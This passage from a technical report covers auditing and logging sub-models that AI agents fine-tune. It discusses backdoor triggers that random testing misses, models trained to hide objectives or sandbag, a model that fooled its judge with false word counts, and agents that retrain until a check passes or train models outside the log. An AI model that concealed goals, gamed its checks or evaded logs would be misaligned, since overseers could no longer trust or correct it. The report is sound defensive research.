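If the sub-model passes all 300 test prompts, the auditor can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. At 100,000 calls a day, that allows up to about 1,000 failures a day. To lower that limit to one failure a day, the auditor would need about 300,000 prompts without a failure, equal to three days of traffic. Testing at that scale is practical only where a program can judge the answers.

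Whether 1,000 failures a day are acceptable depends on how serious they are. A clumsy greeting matters little, but a wrong instruction about a gas heater could kill someone. To test for failures like the second, the auditor should write several hundred prompts about gas heaters instead of relying on random sampling.

The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of ten questions may give the auditor little more information than ten prompts would, and ten prompts with no failures only show that the failure rate is below 26%. The calculation doesn't account for backdoors. If customers never type the trigger phrase, the failure rate in ordinary use is close to zero, but an attacker who knows the phrase can make the model fail every time.

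### Agents that read the data and question both models

Finding a trigger usually requires someone who has read the training data. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave this job to an agent. Their work was aimed at companies that let customers fine-tune large models on uploaded data, since some customers may use the service to remove a model's safeguards.

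They prepared eight harmful fine-tuned models, each made by a different known method, and five harmless ones. A content filter would have passed the training data in all eight harmful cases. The auditor, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, question both the base model and the fine-tuned one, run a safety test of 330 requests, and write code. It then gave a risk score from 0 to 10. Egler and colleagues repeated the audit 20 times for each model and each set of tools, and counted scores above a threshold as alarms. These are the shares of harmful models detected:

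| What the auditor could use | With 1% false alarms | With no false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 0% |
| The standard safety test | 19.4% | 0.6% |
| The training data | 23.1% | 18.1% |
| Data and questions | 20.3% | 5.6% |
| Data, questions, and a safety test adapted to the data | 47.7% | 45.3% |
| All tools | 56.2% | 6.2% |

With questions alone, the auditor found almost nothing, because many of the harmful models behaved normally until a question took the right form. The auditor could learn which form to try from the training data, so an organisation that deletes this data removes most of what a later audit depends on. Even with the data, the auditor did worst on a model trained on number lists from a misaligned teacher, where reading the examples gives no clue.

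The false-alarm rates are uncertain because they come from only 100 audits, 20 for each of five harmless models. A rate of 1% therefore means a single false alarm, and ruling out that one alarm would cut detection from 56.2% to 6.2% when the auditor has all the tools. Some of the false alarms were also arguably correct, because the auditor had noticed that harmless training weakened refusals in a few of the models. Egler and colleagues had to count this as an error because nobody had intended any harm, but a company testing its own sub-models would want to know about the weakened refusals.

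Pooling several audits detected far more harmful models than a single audit. In one version, ten agents audited the same model separately, then another agent read their reports and could investigate further. When the agents could only read the data and question both models, this detected 49.4% of harmful models with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. It takes at least ten times as much compute, so it makes sense mainly for a sub-model that will run an agent or that other systems share. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, is well behind current models, and its audits lasted only about 20 turns, so an auditor built today would probably do better.

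### Models trained to hide something

Auditing is harder when the model has learned to conceal its behaviour. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit 52 invented biases in the programs that score AI answers during training, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate in them, and to hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective. Auditors did worse in a game organised by the UK AI Security Institute, in which they had to find out which of five models were deliberately doing badly on certain tests. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that they classified only one of the five correctly.

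Exercises like these take a lot of people's time, and the same people can't repeat one once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an agent. Their benchmark has 56 models, each trained to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and then trained not to admit it. The agent talks to a model, uses whatever extra tool the experimenters have given it, and then makes ten guesses. The scoring is generous, because the agent succeeds if any guess is right.

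With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. In this tool, a helper model writes a variety of openings, and the model being tested continues them as raw text, without the usual markers for user and assistant. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it left the tool unused in two-thirds of runs, and its success rate stayed close to that of conversation alone.

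Another good tool is to have the model write the user's side of a conversation. One of the 56 models praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed it but treated other people normally. When asked to write user messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, from which the agent worked out the behaviour. An auditor could also have the reply-drafter write customer messages. If many of them came from angry customers asking about a refund policy, somebody should read the replies on that subject.

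How the experimenters had trained a model mattered more than the choice of tool. The average success rate was 51.3% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it and had the weaker of two kinds of concealment training. It was 22.2% for models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger kind, and on those models no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Parent agents train mostly on examples, which suggests their sub-models would resemble the second, harder group, but few parent agents would train a sub-model to conceal anything. None of the tools in the benchmark used the training data or the base model, so an auditor who has both should succeed more often.

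### Asking the model about itself

Sub-models may not be able to report accurately how training has changed them, though asking them would take much less work than testing them. Yoshida and colleagues asked their adapted models whether they had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category. Across six comparisons, the models were right between 12.9% and 31.8% of the time, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing.

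Special training helps models describe their own behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made several hundred versions of one base model, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single extra adapter to make every version describe its own behaviour when the adapter was attached. The adapter also worked on models it had not been trained on. On AuditBench, an agent using it succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% for the next best method in their tests.

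With the adapter attached, though, a model that has none of the behaviours the adapter was trained on tends to report one anyway. On a copy of Marks and colleagues' model, the adapter raised the number of biases reported from 2 to 16 out of 52, but the model never reported the main point, that it was trying to please the scoring program. An auditor would still have found 16 reports on one theme highly suspicious.

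Yoshida and colleagues trained adapters of this sort to report side effects that nobody had planted, which is closer to what an auditor of sub-models needs. On new models and familiar categories, their best design got the direction right 72.6% of the time for one base model and 60.6% for the other. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 64.6% and 53.7%. The gain is small and requires a lot of preparation. Each base model needs its own adapter, so a company could justify the effort only if it limited its agents to one or two base models.

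A different approach is to train for honesty in general. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which the assistant answers a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully says whether its answer was correct. They then gave both the original and the retrained model tasks with a secret second goal, such as booking only one airline's expensive flights, and told them to keep the goal confidential. When questioned, the original model always denied having a secret goal. The retrained model pursued the goal just as often, but it admitted this almost every time and made almost no false confessions when it had no such goal.

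That result may not carry over to a goal that a model learned in training. Li and colleagues wrote the secret goal into the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat something it could read. The document assistant has no written instruction to trust the newest file, and it may be unable to describe the habit.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train a model to write a confession after its main answer, reporting whether it followed its instructions. A separate reward depends only on the confession's honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases. That percentage is a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If it broke them in a fifth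 of cases, it would have failed to confess in about 22% of those.

A model could also learn to trick the judge that scores its confessions. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the reward. If a lie would fool the judge half the time, an honest confession earns more as long as it convinces the judge more often than that, and a model that cheated can easily show how. In one experiment, the model learned to fool a weak judge by writing false word counts after its sentences. The same judge scored its confessions, yet they became more accurate during training.

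When confessions failed, it was mostly because the model was confused and didn't know it had done anything wrong. This is a serious limit for sub-models, because many of their faults are of this kind. For example, a reply-drafter trained on mislabelled complaints has no reason to think the labels were wrong. Barak and colleagues also point out that a model may answer honestly when asked about a problem but not mention others that nobody thought to ask about.

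An auditor should do any honesty training on a copy of the sub-model, because the training changes the model and the company wants to know about the version it will use.

### Comparing the two models from the inside

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and transforms the list layer by layer before it predicts the next token. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject shifts these numbers even when the model reads something unrelated. They fed 10,000 random pieces of web text to a base model and its fine-tuned version, and recorded the activations *h* at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens. For token position *j*, the average difference is

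$$\bar{\delta}_j = \text{average of } \left( h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_j^{\text{base}} \right)$$

The experimenters then translated this difference into the words it most resembles. They also added a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model wrote, which exaggerates whatever training changed. With the difference added, a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes was asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, and it wrote about a cake-baking method instead.

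In a test on 33 fine-tuned models, an agent that saw the method's results and could ask five questions identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The method also detected a preference for cats in a model trained only on lists of numbers, although no one could have noticed that preference by reading the training data.

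Minder and colleagues themselves warn that artificial test models make this look easier than it is. If every training example is about cakes, a constant bias towards cakes slightly improves the model's score, and the method detects that bias. When they added unrelated text equal to a tenth of the training data, the traces became much fainter. With equal amounts of both, none of the agents could reliably name the subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

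Sub-models trained by agents may be as narrow as these test models, so the method could suit them better than it suits a large general assistant. But a parent agent that follows good practice mixes in examples of polite refusals and keeps some older data, and both would weaken the traces. The auditor also already knows that the reply-drafter was trained on customer support, so the method is useful only when it turns up a word unrelated to that subject.

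Kocher and colleagues get further with less access. Their method needs only the score, or logit, that each model gives to every possible next token *v* after a text *x*:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

One method lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each of 30 positions in 1,000 random texts, then counts which tokens come up most often across these lists. This works even for tokens the model would never write, because a rise from very unlikely to slightly less unlikely still counts. The method beat activation differences at every level of dilution tested, including when the training data was mixed with twice as much unrelated text.

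For a copy of Marks and colleagues' model, the list included words connected with about a third of the 52 biases. "Kotlin", a programming language, and "chocolate" were near the top, as was "AI", the theme linking all the biases. Running the method on Spanish and other non-English text also brought up colour words, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish. An auditor should therefore run the method on the kind of text the sub-model will handle. The list contains only words, so the auditor still has to ask the model about chocolate, for example, to find out what it learned.

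These comparisons need two closely related models. If the parent agent trained a sub-model from scratch, or the original base model is lost, the auditor can try a method that matches internal features across models with different designs. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) presents one such method as a first step in looking for unknown differences, which other methods must then confirm.

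### What an alarm is worth

Suppose one sub-model in 1,000 is harmful, and a test catches half of the harmful ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. That is close to the best result in Egler and colleagues' table. Out of 100,000 sub-models, 100 are harmful and the test catches 50 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The chance that a flagged sub-model is really harmful is

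$$\frac{50}{50 + 999} \approx 0.048$$

so about 5% of alarms are right. Passing the test doesn't prove much either. It lowers the chance that a sub-model is harmful from one in 1,000 to about one in 2,000.

Nobody has measured what share of agent-trained sub-models are harmful, and the figure depends on what counts as harmful. If one in 100 were, about a third of the alarms would be correct.

The test is still useful even if few of its alarms are correct. The company whose 60 agents each train five classifiers a week would get about three false alarms a week and a correct one every seven weeks or so, few enough for one person to investigate them all. As with a judge's flags, each alarm calls for a closer look, and staff must not get used to dismissing alarms because 19 out of 20 are false. An alarm should delay the release until a slower, different kind of test has finished.

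If that second test were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, a sub-model that failed both would be harmful about 71% of the time. But only a quarter of harmful sub-models would fail both, so the second test has to be more sensitive than the first if passing it is enough to clear a sub-model. Two audits by the same agent would also tend to make the same mistakes. It would be better to pair an agent that reads the data with a list of words whose scores rose.

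Choosing which sub-models to test can raise the share of correct alarms as much as a second test does. Suppose the company concentrates on sub-models with a warning sign in their history, such as a sudden jump in reward or a teacher with the same base model, and one in 20 of these is harmful. Then 72% of the original test's alarms would be correct. The company shouldn't test only those sub-models, because one without warning signs can still do great harm if it controls something important. For a classifier that sorts one batch of messages, reading a random sample of its output is enough. A sub-model that stays in service should go through the paired comparison both near and far from its task. One that runs an agent or changes a shared model should also get the pooled audits and human review.

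### Testing a model that keeps changing

A sub-model that learns from the previous week's messages is a new model every week, so old test results don't automatically apply to it. But if the company tests every weekly version with a 1% false-alarm rate, a harmless sub-model has a 41% chance of setting off at least one false alarm in a year. Automatically restoring the previous version after each alarm would therefore sometimes discard a good update.

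Retries are more dangerous. Suppose the parent agent responds to an alarm by retraining with a different random seed and submitting the result. If the data contain a flaw that the test catches half the time, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is

$$1 - 0.5^3 = 87.5\%$$

This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to evade the test. After an alarm, the agent should have to explain what caused the problem and what it changed. A new version trained on the same data should count as the same case.

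Slow drift is easy to miss. If a sub-model complies with 5% of dangerous requests and each weekly update adds half a percentage point, the rate reaches 15% after 20 weeks. Yet in a test of 400 requests, each update adds only two harmful answers, which looks like noise. An auditor who compares each version only with the last one may never notice the change, whereas comparing it with the original base model would reveal it within a couple of months. The auditor therefore needs to keep the base model, its answers, and a fixed set of questions for as long as the sub-model is in use. Each round should also include some new questions, in case the fixed ones have ended up in the training data.

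A full audit every week would be excessive for most sub-models. The company can run the fixed questions and the word list automatically on every version, and save the full audit for larger changes, such as a new source of data, a new reward, a different base model or permission to use a new tool. The sub-model also needs a new test when the software around it changes.

### Whether the parent agent may test its own sub-model

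The parent agent has to test its sub-model as it works to tell whether training is helping. It also has more information about the data than any other tester, including which examples it threw out, which labels were doubtful and which instructions it used only in training. An outside auditor might need days to work out which questions would expose a fault, while the parent agent could list them in a minute.

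Overseers should give little weight to an agent's own judgement that its sub-model is sound, because an agent that misread the data or took a shortcut will probably repeat the fault in its tests or its report. If the agent and the sub-model share a base model, the agent is also unlikely to notice anything odd about a quirk that the sub-model picked up from it.

Anyone can check a fault that the parent agent reports by running the same prompt again. The company can therefore accept the parent agent's reports of faults, and get its evidence that the sub-model works from another source. The parent agent would give a separate auditor the sub-model and its data, along with the parent agent's own test results and a list of suspected weaknesses. The auditor would test those weaknesses first, then run its own tests that the parent agent has never seen.

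That auditor can be another AI agent with no stake in the task, preferably from a different model family so it is less likely to share the parent agent's blind spots. Any agent that reads the training data can come across text meant to mislead it, such as a note saying the data have already passed a safety review. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their auditor with planted text and failed, though they think a more skilled attacker might succeed. For a sub-model that could do serious harm, a person should read some of the transcripts as well as the auditor's score.

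## What the training log must record and how it is protected

Suppose the chat service on a company's website tells a customer to ignore a product recall. The answer came from a LoRA adapter that a parent agent trained last month. An investigator can reproduce the fault but can't tell from the weights who asked for the model or what data it was trained on. The agent's context was lost when its task ended, so only a log can supply this information.

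The training log must record what an investigator would need to know about a run. This includes who or what started it, under which instruction, and which base model, data, code, reward and settings went into it. The log must also record which checkpoints the agent tried and rejected, the test results, and where the model is running now.

### One complete record

This invented record describes the run that produced the reply-drafter, a LoRA fine-tune on the 20,000 examples in the earlier data manifest.

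| Field | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Run 417, started 4 November 2026, 09:12 | Training service |
| Requester | Head of support, task 2291 | Task system |
| Instruction | "Draft replies to support messages for staff to check" (full text on file) | Task system |
| Parent agent | Agent 17: GPT-5.4 in Codex, standing instructions 77c4… | Agent platform |
| Reason for training | "The untrained model ignores our refund rules" | Agent |
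| Approval | Standing approval 12: LoRA runs on support data, for drafts that staff check; expires 31 January 2027 | Approval system |
| Base model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 2c71… | Training service |
| Starting checkpoint | None, began from the base model | Training service |
| Data | Manifest b5d0…, training file 3b9e… | Data gateway |
| Code and machine | Script 8e14…, software image d763…, one H100 | Training service |
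| Objective | Log-probability of each reply, equal weights; no reward function; no training-only instruction | Training service, from the script |
| Settings | Rank 16, learning rate 0.0001, batches of 16, two passes, seed 17 | Training service |
| Earlier attempts | Run 415 ran out of memory; the model from run 416 never ended its replies | Training service |
| Checkpoints | Steps 500, 1,000, 1,500, 2,000 and 2,500, with the validation loss of each | Training service |
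| Choice of checkpoint | Step 1,500, "lowest validation loss" | Agent |
| Tests | 268 of 300 hidden messages answered acceptably; complied with 23 of 400 dangerous requests (base model: 20) | Evaluation service |
| Output | Adapter 6f02…, 81 MB | Training service |
| Release | Approved by the owner of the staff reply tool, 5 November | Approval system |
| Deployment | Staff reply tool, from 5 November | Serving platform |

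The agent wrote only two of these entries. Both are useful because no other system has access to the agent's reasons, but an investigator should treat them as the agent's own account. The fields for a reward function and a training-only instruction contain "no" instead of staying blank, because a blank could mean that nobody checked.

The log needs the full original wording of the instruction. In Irregular's experiment, whether the agent had overstepped depended on what the request left unspecified, and a summary such as "fix the query application" would not have shown that. The entry for the parent agent identifies the model less precisely than it appears to. GPT-5.4 runs on its provider's machines, so the company can record a version name but can't hash the weights.

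Research agents already keep logs for their own use. The template that Yu and colleagues gave their agent requires exact scores, file paths and a specific cause for every failure. It has no fields for the requester, hashes or deployment, though a benchmark run hardly needs them. The agent fills in the whole log itself, and its instructions include promptly removing unnecessary copies of large checkpoints. Removing them saves disk space during a ten-hour run, but in a company it could destroy evidence.

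### Following a fault from one model to the next

Each record identifies by hash what went into a run and what came out, so two records join wherever one run's output is another's input. Together they form a *lineage graph*, a map of which models, datasets and services came from which. Here are six records from the same company:

| Record | Made from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Run 417 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training file 3b9e… | Adapter 6f02… |
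| Run 455 | Adapter 6f02…, November messages | Adapter c818… |
| Run 461 | Replies written by adapter 6f02… | Classifier 90ad… |
| Deployment 88 | Adapter 6f02… | Staff reply tool |
| Deployment 93 | Adapter c818… | Website chat |
| Deployment 97 | Classifier 90ad… | Refund queue |

The investigator starts from the website chat and works backwards. The chat uses adapter c818…, which run 455 produced by continuing training from 6f02…. Tests show that 6f02… gives the same bad advice about recalls, so the fault dates from run 417 or earlier. If record 455 also cites standing approval 12, the investigator has found a second problem, because that approval covered drafts for staff to check, not answers sent straight to customers.

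Then the search runs forwards. If *U(m)* is everything made from *m* or running on it, the affected set is

$$U(m) \,\cup\, U(U(m)) \,\cup\, U(U(U(m))) \,\cup\, \dots$$

continued until a round adds nothing new. For 6f02…, the first round finds run 455's adapter, run 461's classifier and the staff reply tool. The next finds the website chat and the refund queue. Three services depend on the faulty adapter, though only one of them loads it. They may not all be faulty. The refund classifier can't give advice about recalls, but it may have learned some other distortion from the same replies, so it belongs on the list of things to test.

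Long chains like this are normal for agent-trained models. In the runs that Yu and colleagues analysed, agents continued from their best earlier model 322 times and went back to the base model only 133 times. A log that recorded only the original base model would leave out most of this history. Gao and colleagues also saw GPT-5.4 merge models, which gives a sub-model two parents. Merging a file, compressing it or converting it to another format changes its hash, so the new file can't be traced to what it was made from unless the log records each of these steps.

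### What existing formats cover

Companies already have several formats for parts of this record. An *experiment tracker*, such as MLflow or Weights & Biases, is a database researchers use to compare training runs. A *bill of materials* lists a product's components, so that a company can find every product containing a faulty one. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main formats for software, now have fields for AI models and datasets. A *signed model* comes with a cryptographic signature over its files. A *build attestation* is a signed statement of what went into a file, generated by the system that built it.

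| Format | What it covers well | What it lacks for training started by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment tracker | Settings, scores, code version, failed attempts | The training script usually writes the entries, so the agent controls them; the "user" is whatever account ran the job |
| SPDX | Training and test data, settings, relationships between components | Standard fields for the wording of the instruction, the limits of the approval and rejected checkpoints |
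| CycloneDX | A model's ancestors, datasets, test results and manufacturing steps | The same fields |
| Signed model | Who signed the files, and whether they have changed since | Anything about how the model came to exist |
| Build attestation | Inputs, parameters and output, signed by the build system | Test results, reasons, and possibly data downloaded during the run |

SPDX comes closest to describing delegation. Its current version can name a software agent as a creator and record that one party delegated an action to another. But a bill of materials usually describes a finished release, and the failed attempts may be gone by then.

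Build attestations fit the run itself better. SLSA, a widely used framework for them, requires at its stricter level that the build steps can't reach the signing key. A training run needs this separation because the parent agent writes the build steps. The attestations are less reliable for data, since SLSA treats the list of dependencies that a build fetches as best effort and it may miss a dataset fetched halfway through a run. The company therefore has to add the data gateway's own log.

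The company probably does not need a new format, because all of these except the bare signature allow extra fields. It could add the requester, instruction, approval and rejected attempts to the build attestation, then generate a bill of materials from it whenever a sub-model goes into service.

### Keeping the log intact

The training service should create the record before it gives the job a processor, and should hash the files it actually loads. The log is complete only if the agent has no other way to train. A small classifier needs no graphics processor, so the agent could train one in its own workspace without creating a record. The serving platform's check for approved hashes would keep most such models out of service, but it would not catch a classifier that the agent uses only inside its workspace. To record those classifiers, the workspace would need to log the files that the agent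 creates.

The log's storage should be append-only, which means programs can add entries but can't change or delete them. Corrections and later events, such as a new deployment, become new entries that refer to the original entry.

An administrator with access to the disks could still rewrite an entry. A *hash tree* makes that detectable. The log software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains:

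$$h_{\text{parent}} = H(h_{\text{left}} \,\Vert\, h_{\text{right}})$$

Changing one character of one entry changes the root. To prove that run 417 is in the log, the software supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the auditor recomputes the path from the entry up to the root. For a million entries, that takes

$$\lceil \log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \rceil = 20$$

hashes, or 640 bytes if each is 32 bytes long. Doubling the size of the log adds one more hash. Web browsers rely on public logs of this kind to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

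Someone outside the company has to hold a copy of the root. Otherwise, an administrator could rewrite an entry and rebuild the tree without detection. If the log software sends the root to an outside auditor every hour, a rewritten tree won't match the auditor's copy, though entries added since the last copy can still be changed without detection.

A hash tree also can't show that an entry was never written. To detect that, the company needs a separate record, such as the bill for processor time. If the bill shows 61 hours and the logged runs account for 54, someone should find out what happened in the other seven.

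### What storage costs

Log entries take up little space: a million entries of 5 kilobytes each would fit in 5 GB. Checkpoints are much larger, and agents can produce a lot of them. In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.4 made 586 training iterations over the 28 PostTrainBench tasks, while GLM-5.2 made only 140. Of GPT-5.4's iterations, 112 improved on what it had before.

At two bytes per weight, an adapter with 30 million weights takes about 60 MB, and a full model with four billion weights takes 8 GB.

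| What the company keeps from GPT-5.4's runs | As 60 MB adapters | As 8 GB full models |
|---|---|---|
| All 586 iterations | 35 GB | 4.7 TB |
| The 112 that brought an improvement | 6.7 GB | 0.9 TB |

GPT-5.4 rarely trained all the weights, so its real total would be nearer the lower figures. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, storing all the adapters would cost 70 cents a month and storing all the full models would cost $94. Renting processors for 28 ten-hour runs costs roughly $640 to $780 at the prices Rank and colleagues assume. Keeping every full model for seven or eight months would therefore cost about as much as the processor time that produced them, while keeping every adapter for that long would cost less than $6.

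A company can keep log entries and hashes permanently. It should keep the training file, the code and the chosen checkpoint for as long as the sub-model, or anything downstream of it in the lineage graph, is in service, and for some time afterwards because complaints arrive late. It could delete rejected full-model checkpoints after 90 days, unless an investigation is open, but keep their scores and hashes. Some laws set minimum retention periods, which override these.

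The company should also keep its own copy of the base model, because a public repository can withdraw a model at any time.

### Re-running the training

Hashes protect an entry from later changes, but they don't ensure that it was accurate when written. The most direct way to check its accuracy is to run the training again from the recorded inputs and compare the results. If a run costs thirty cents, a company can repeat all of it.

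Training twice on the same inputs doesn't always give the same weights, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can change the result. For example, in arithmetic that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics processor splits long sums into parts that may finish in a different order each time, and the small differences can grow over thousands of training steps.

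Software settings that fix the order can solve this, but they reduce speed somewhat. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) reproduced 2,100 training steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. To restart from the middle of a run, they needed a checkpoint containing the weights, the optimiser's running averages and step counters, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generator and the place reached in the data. If the optimiser keeps two 32-bit averages for every weight, a 60 MB adapter needs a checkpoint of about 300 MB.

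For longer runs, an auditor can repeat a sample of the training steps. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed *proof-of-learning*, in which the trainer saves intermediate states of the model. A verifier then repeats the parts of training with the largest changes and accepts results that are close enough to the saved states. Later researchers found ways to forge such records, partly by exploiting the tolerance for small differences.

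Xia and colleagues designed their system for a company that pays an outside provider to fine-tune a model and suspects it of skipping work. The provider records a hash for every step and seals the whole sequence. Only then does the auditor pick steps at random, restore the nearest earlier checkpoint and repeat the training from there. If *k* of *N* steps are false and the auditor picks *s*, the chance of picking at least one false step is

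$$1 - \binom{N-k}{s} \Big/ \binom{N}{s}$$

If ten of 200 training steps are checked at random, the chance of catching at least one false step is 5% when one step is false, 41% when ten are and over 99.9% when a hundred are. Spot checks are therefore very likely to expose a provider that skips half the work, but they will usually miss a single altered step.

Xia and colleagues tried to improve an audit's chance of finding a faulty step by focusing on steps with unusual losses or update sizes. This flagged 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate, but only 1 of 15 where the trainer had skipped the update. For the same chance of finding a faulty step, the method cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two settings with altered learning rates, but raised it by 38% when skipped updates looked normal.

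### Secure hardware and mathematical proofs

Replay requires the auditor to see the data and the weights, and a provider may refuse to show them. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) move the checking into a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't look into. Training runs on ordinary graphics processors, which also save hashes and intermediate results. Afterwards, the protected part repeats a sample of small blocks of the training, each covering a few layers of the model over a few steps.

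The recording lengthened LoRA training by 13% to 17% and produced 115 to 152 GB of audit data for every 2,048 examples. At that rate, one pass over the reply-drafter's 20,000 examples would produce more than a terabyte of audit data for an 81 MB adapter.

An audit is much more likely to detect replaced training data if it focuses on the blocks where data enter. Jin and colleagues calculate that if a provider has replaced a tenth of the training examples, checking 20% of all blocks would detect the replacement 36% of the time, while checking 10% of the blocks where data enter would detect it 98% of the time. Detection depends on the customer having hashed the data beforehand. A parent agent assembles its own data, so the data gateway has to produce the hash.

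A *zero-knowledge proof* shows mathematically, without revealing the data or weights, that a computation was done correctly. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses one to tie the final weights to the hash of the base model, a description of the training program and a fixed commitment to the dataset. The middle of the sample record contains the same facts.

Such a proof takes seconds at most to check but much longer to produce. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) needed 122 to 249 seconds to prove one LoRA step on a single example, with models of 3 to 13 billion weights. Locking in the values that the proof refers to took another 156 to 554 seconds. Even without that extra time, proving one pass over the reply-drafter's examples would keep a processor busy for 28 to 58 days. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a survey by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), estimates that the proof takes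 about a thousand times as much computation as the step itself.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, avoid most of this computation by instead proving how well a finished model predicts text that the auditor chose. The computation their method needs doesn't depend on how long the training took. The proof could support the test results in a log, but none of the entries about how the training went.

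| Method | What it can confirm | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full re-run | The recorded inputs lead to the recorded weights | The same as the original training |
| Sampled replay (Xia and colleagues) | The sampled steps happened as recorded | Repeating those steps, plus full checkpoints |
| Secure hardware (Jin and colleagues) | The same, without showing anyone the weights | 13–17% more training time and a great deal of storage |
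| Proof of each step (Liao and colleagues) | Every step, without showing data or weights | About 1,000 times the training |
| Proof about the finished model (Liang and colleagues) | Its performance on chosen text | 41–59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, 131 seconds at 13 billion |

None of these methods can show that the training was a good idea. If a parent agent plants a trigger phrase in its data and the gateway records that data correctly, the run will pass every check in the table. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude such harmful data from the scope of their replay system.

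For most companies that train on their own machines, occasional full re-runs and records made outside the agent are a better use of money than zero-knowledge proofs. The proofs make more sense when a customer or regulator has to check a run without seeing the data, but at present only for very short runs.

### Private data in the log

A complete log stores customers' messages, employees' requests and old models that can reproduce both together in one place. An employee might also object that the log keeps a permanent record of everything they ask an agent to do. These are good reasons to keep the sensitive contents in a separate store with its own retention limits, to put only their hashes in the permanent log, and to record who looks up what.

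A plain hash doesn't protect short pieces of data such as phone numbers, because anyone can hash every possible number and see which one matches. Adding a long random number, called a salt, before hashing prevents this, and Xia and colleagues do so for every step they record. If a customer asks the company to delete a message, the company can erase the message and its salt. The hash left in the log then reveals nothing, and the hash tree remains valid.

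Once the message is deleted, nobody can repeat the run exactly. The company also has to deal with the models that learned from the message, including the old checkpoints it kept as evidence. It can use the lineage graph to find them. The log should record the deletion so that an investigator doesn't mistake the gap for tampering.

### Logs that nobody reads

The company with 60 agents trains 300 sub-models a week. If each takes about 21 attempts, as many as GPT-5.4 needed on PostTrainBench, the log grows by more than 6,000 training runs a week, and nobody will read them all. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control already lags behind what AI can do, and an unread log would do little to change that.

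Software can check every record as it arrives and raise an alert when a model in service has no record, an approval has expired, a teacher has the same base model as the sub-model, a reward jumps suddenly, or an agent has retrained on the same data after a failed test. These checks require no judgement if the fields are completed consistently, which is another reason to have the platform fill them in.

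People can then read the flagged records and a small random sample of the rest. If 5% of records share a fault that the software doesn't look for, someone who reads ten random records a week has a 40% chance of seeing it in the first week and an 87% chance within four. The reader needs enough time to open the training file as well as the summary.

The company should also practise using the log. Twice a year, someone could pick a sub-model in service and time the search for its training data, its approval and every service that depends on it. If the search takes two weeks or ends at a file that nobody can identify, the company can fix the problem before a customer is harmed.

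## What laws and developers' own rules require

No law yet requires most of the logging described so far. Suppose a parent agent at a company in the European Union fine-tunes a model with four billion weights for ten hours on one H100, the same budget as in the PostTrainBench run, and the company puts the sub-model into service. Most of the company's legal duties depend on what the sub-model does once it is running, though a few depend on how much computing the run used.

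### Whether the run creates a new general-purpose model

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, and for AI systems. The law firm CMS's guide *General-purpose AI models* compares the models to building blocks, which become part of a system once somebody adds components such as a user interface. The provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of its training data. These duties have applied since August 2025.

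Fine-tuning someone else's model can make a company the provider of a new one. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at one third of the computing used to train the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is one third of $10^{23}$ operations, or one third of $10^{25}$ if the original is among the most capable models.

An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second in the number format usual for training, and a real job might reach 30% of that. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, so the run uses about

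$$0.3 \times 10^{15} \times 36{,}000 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{19}$$

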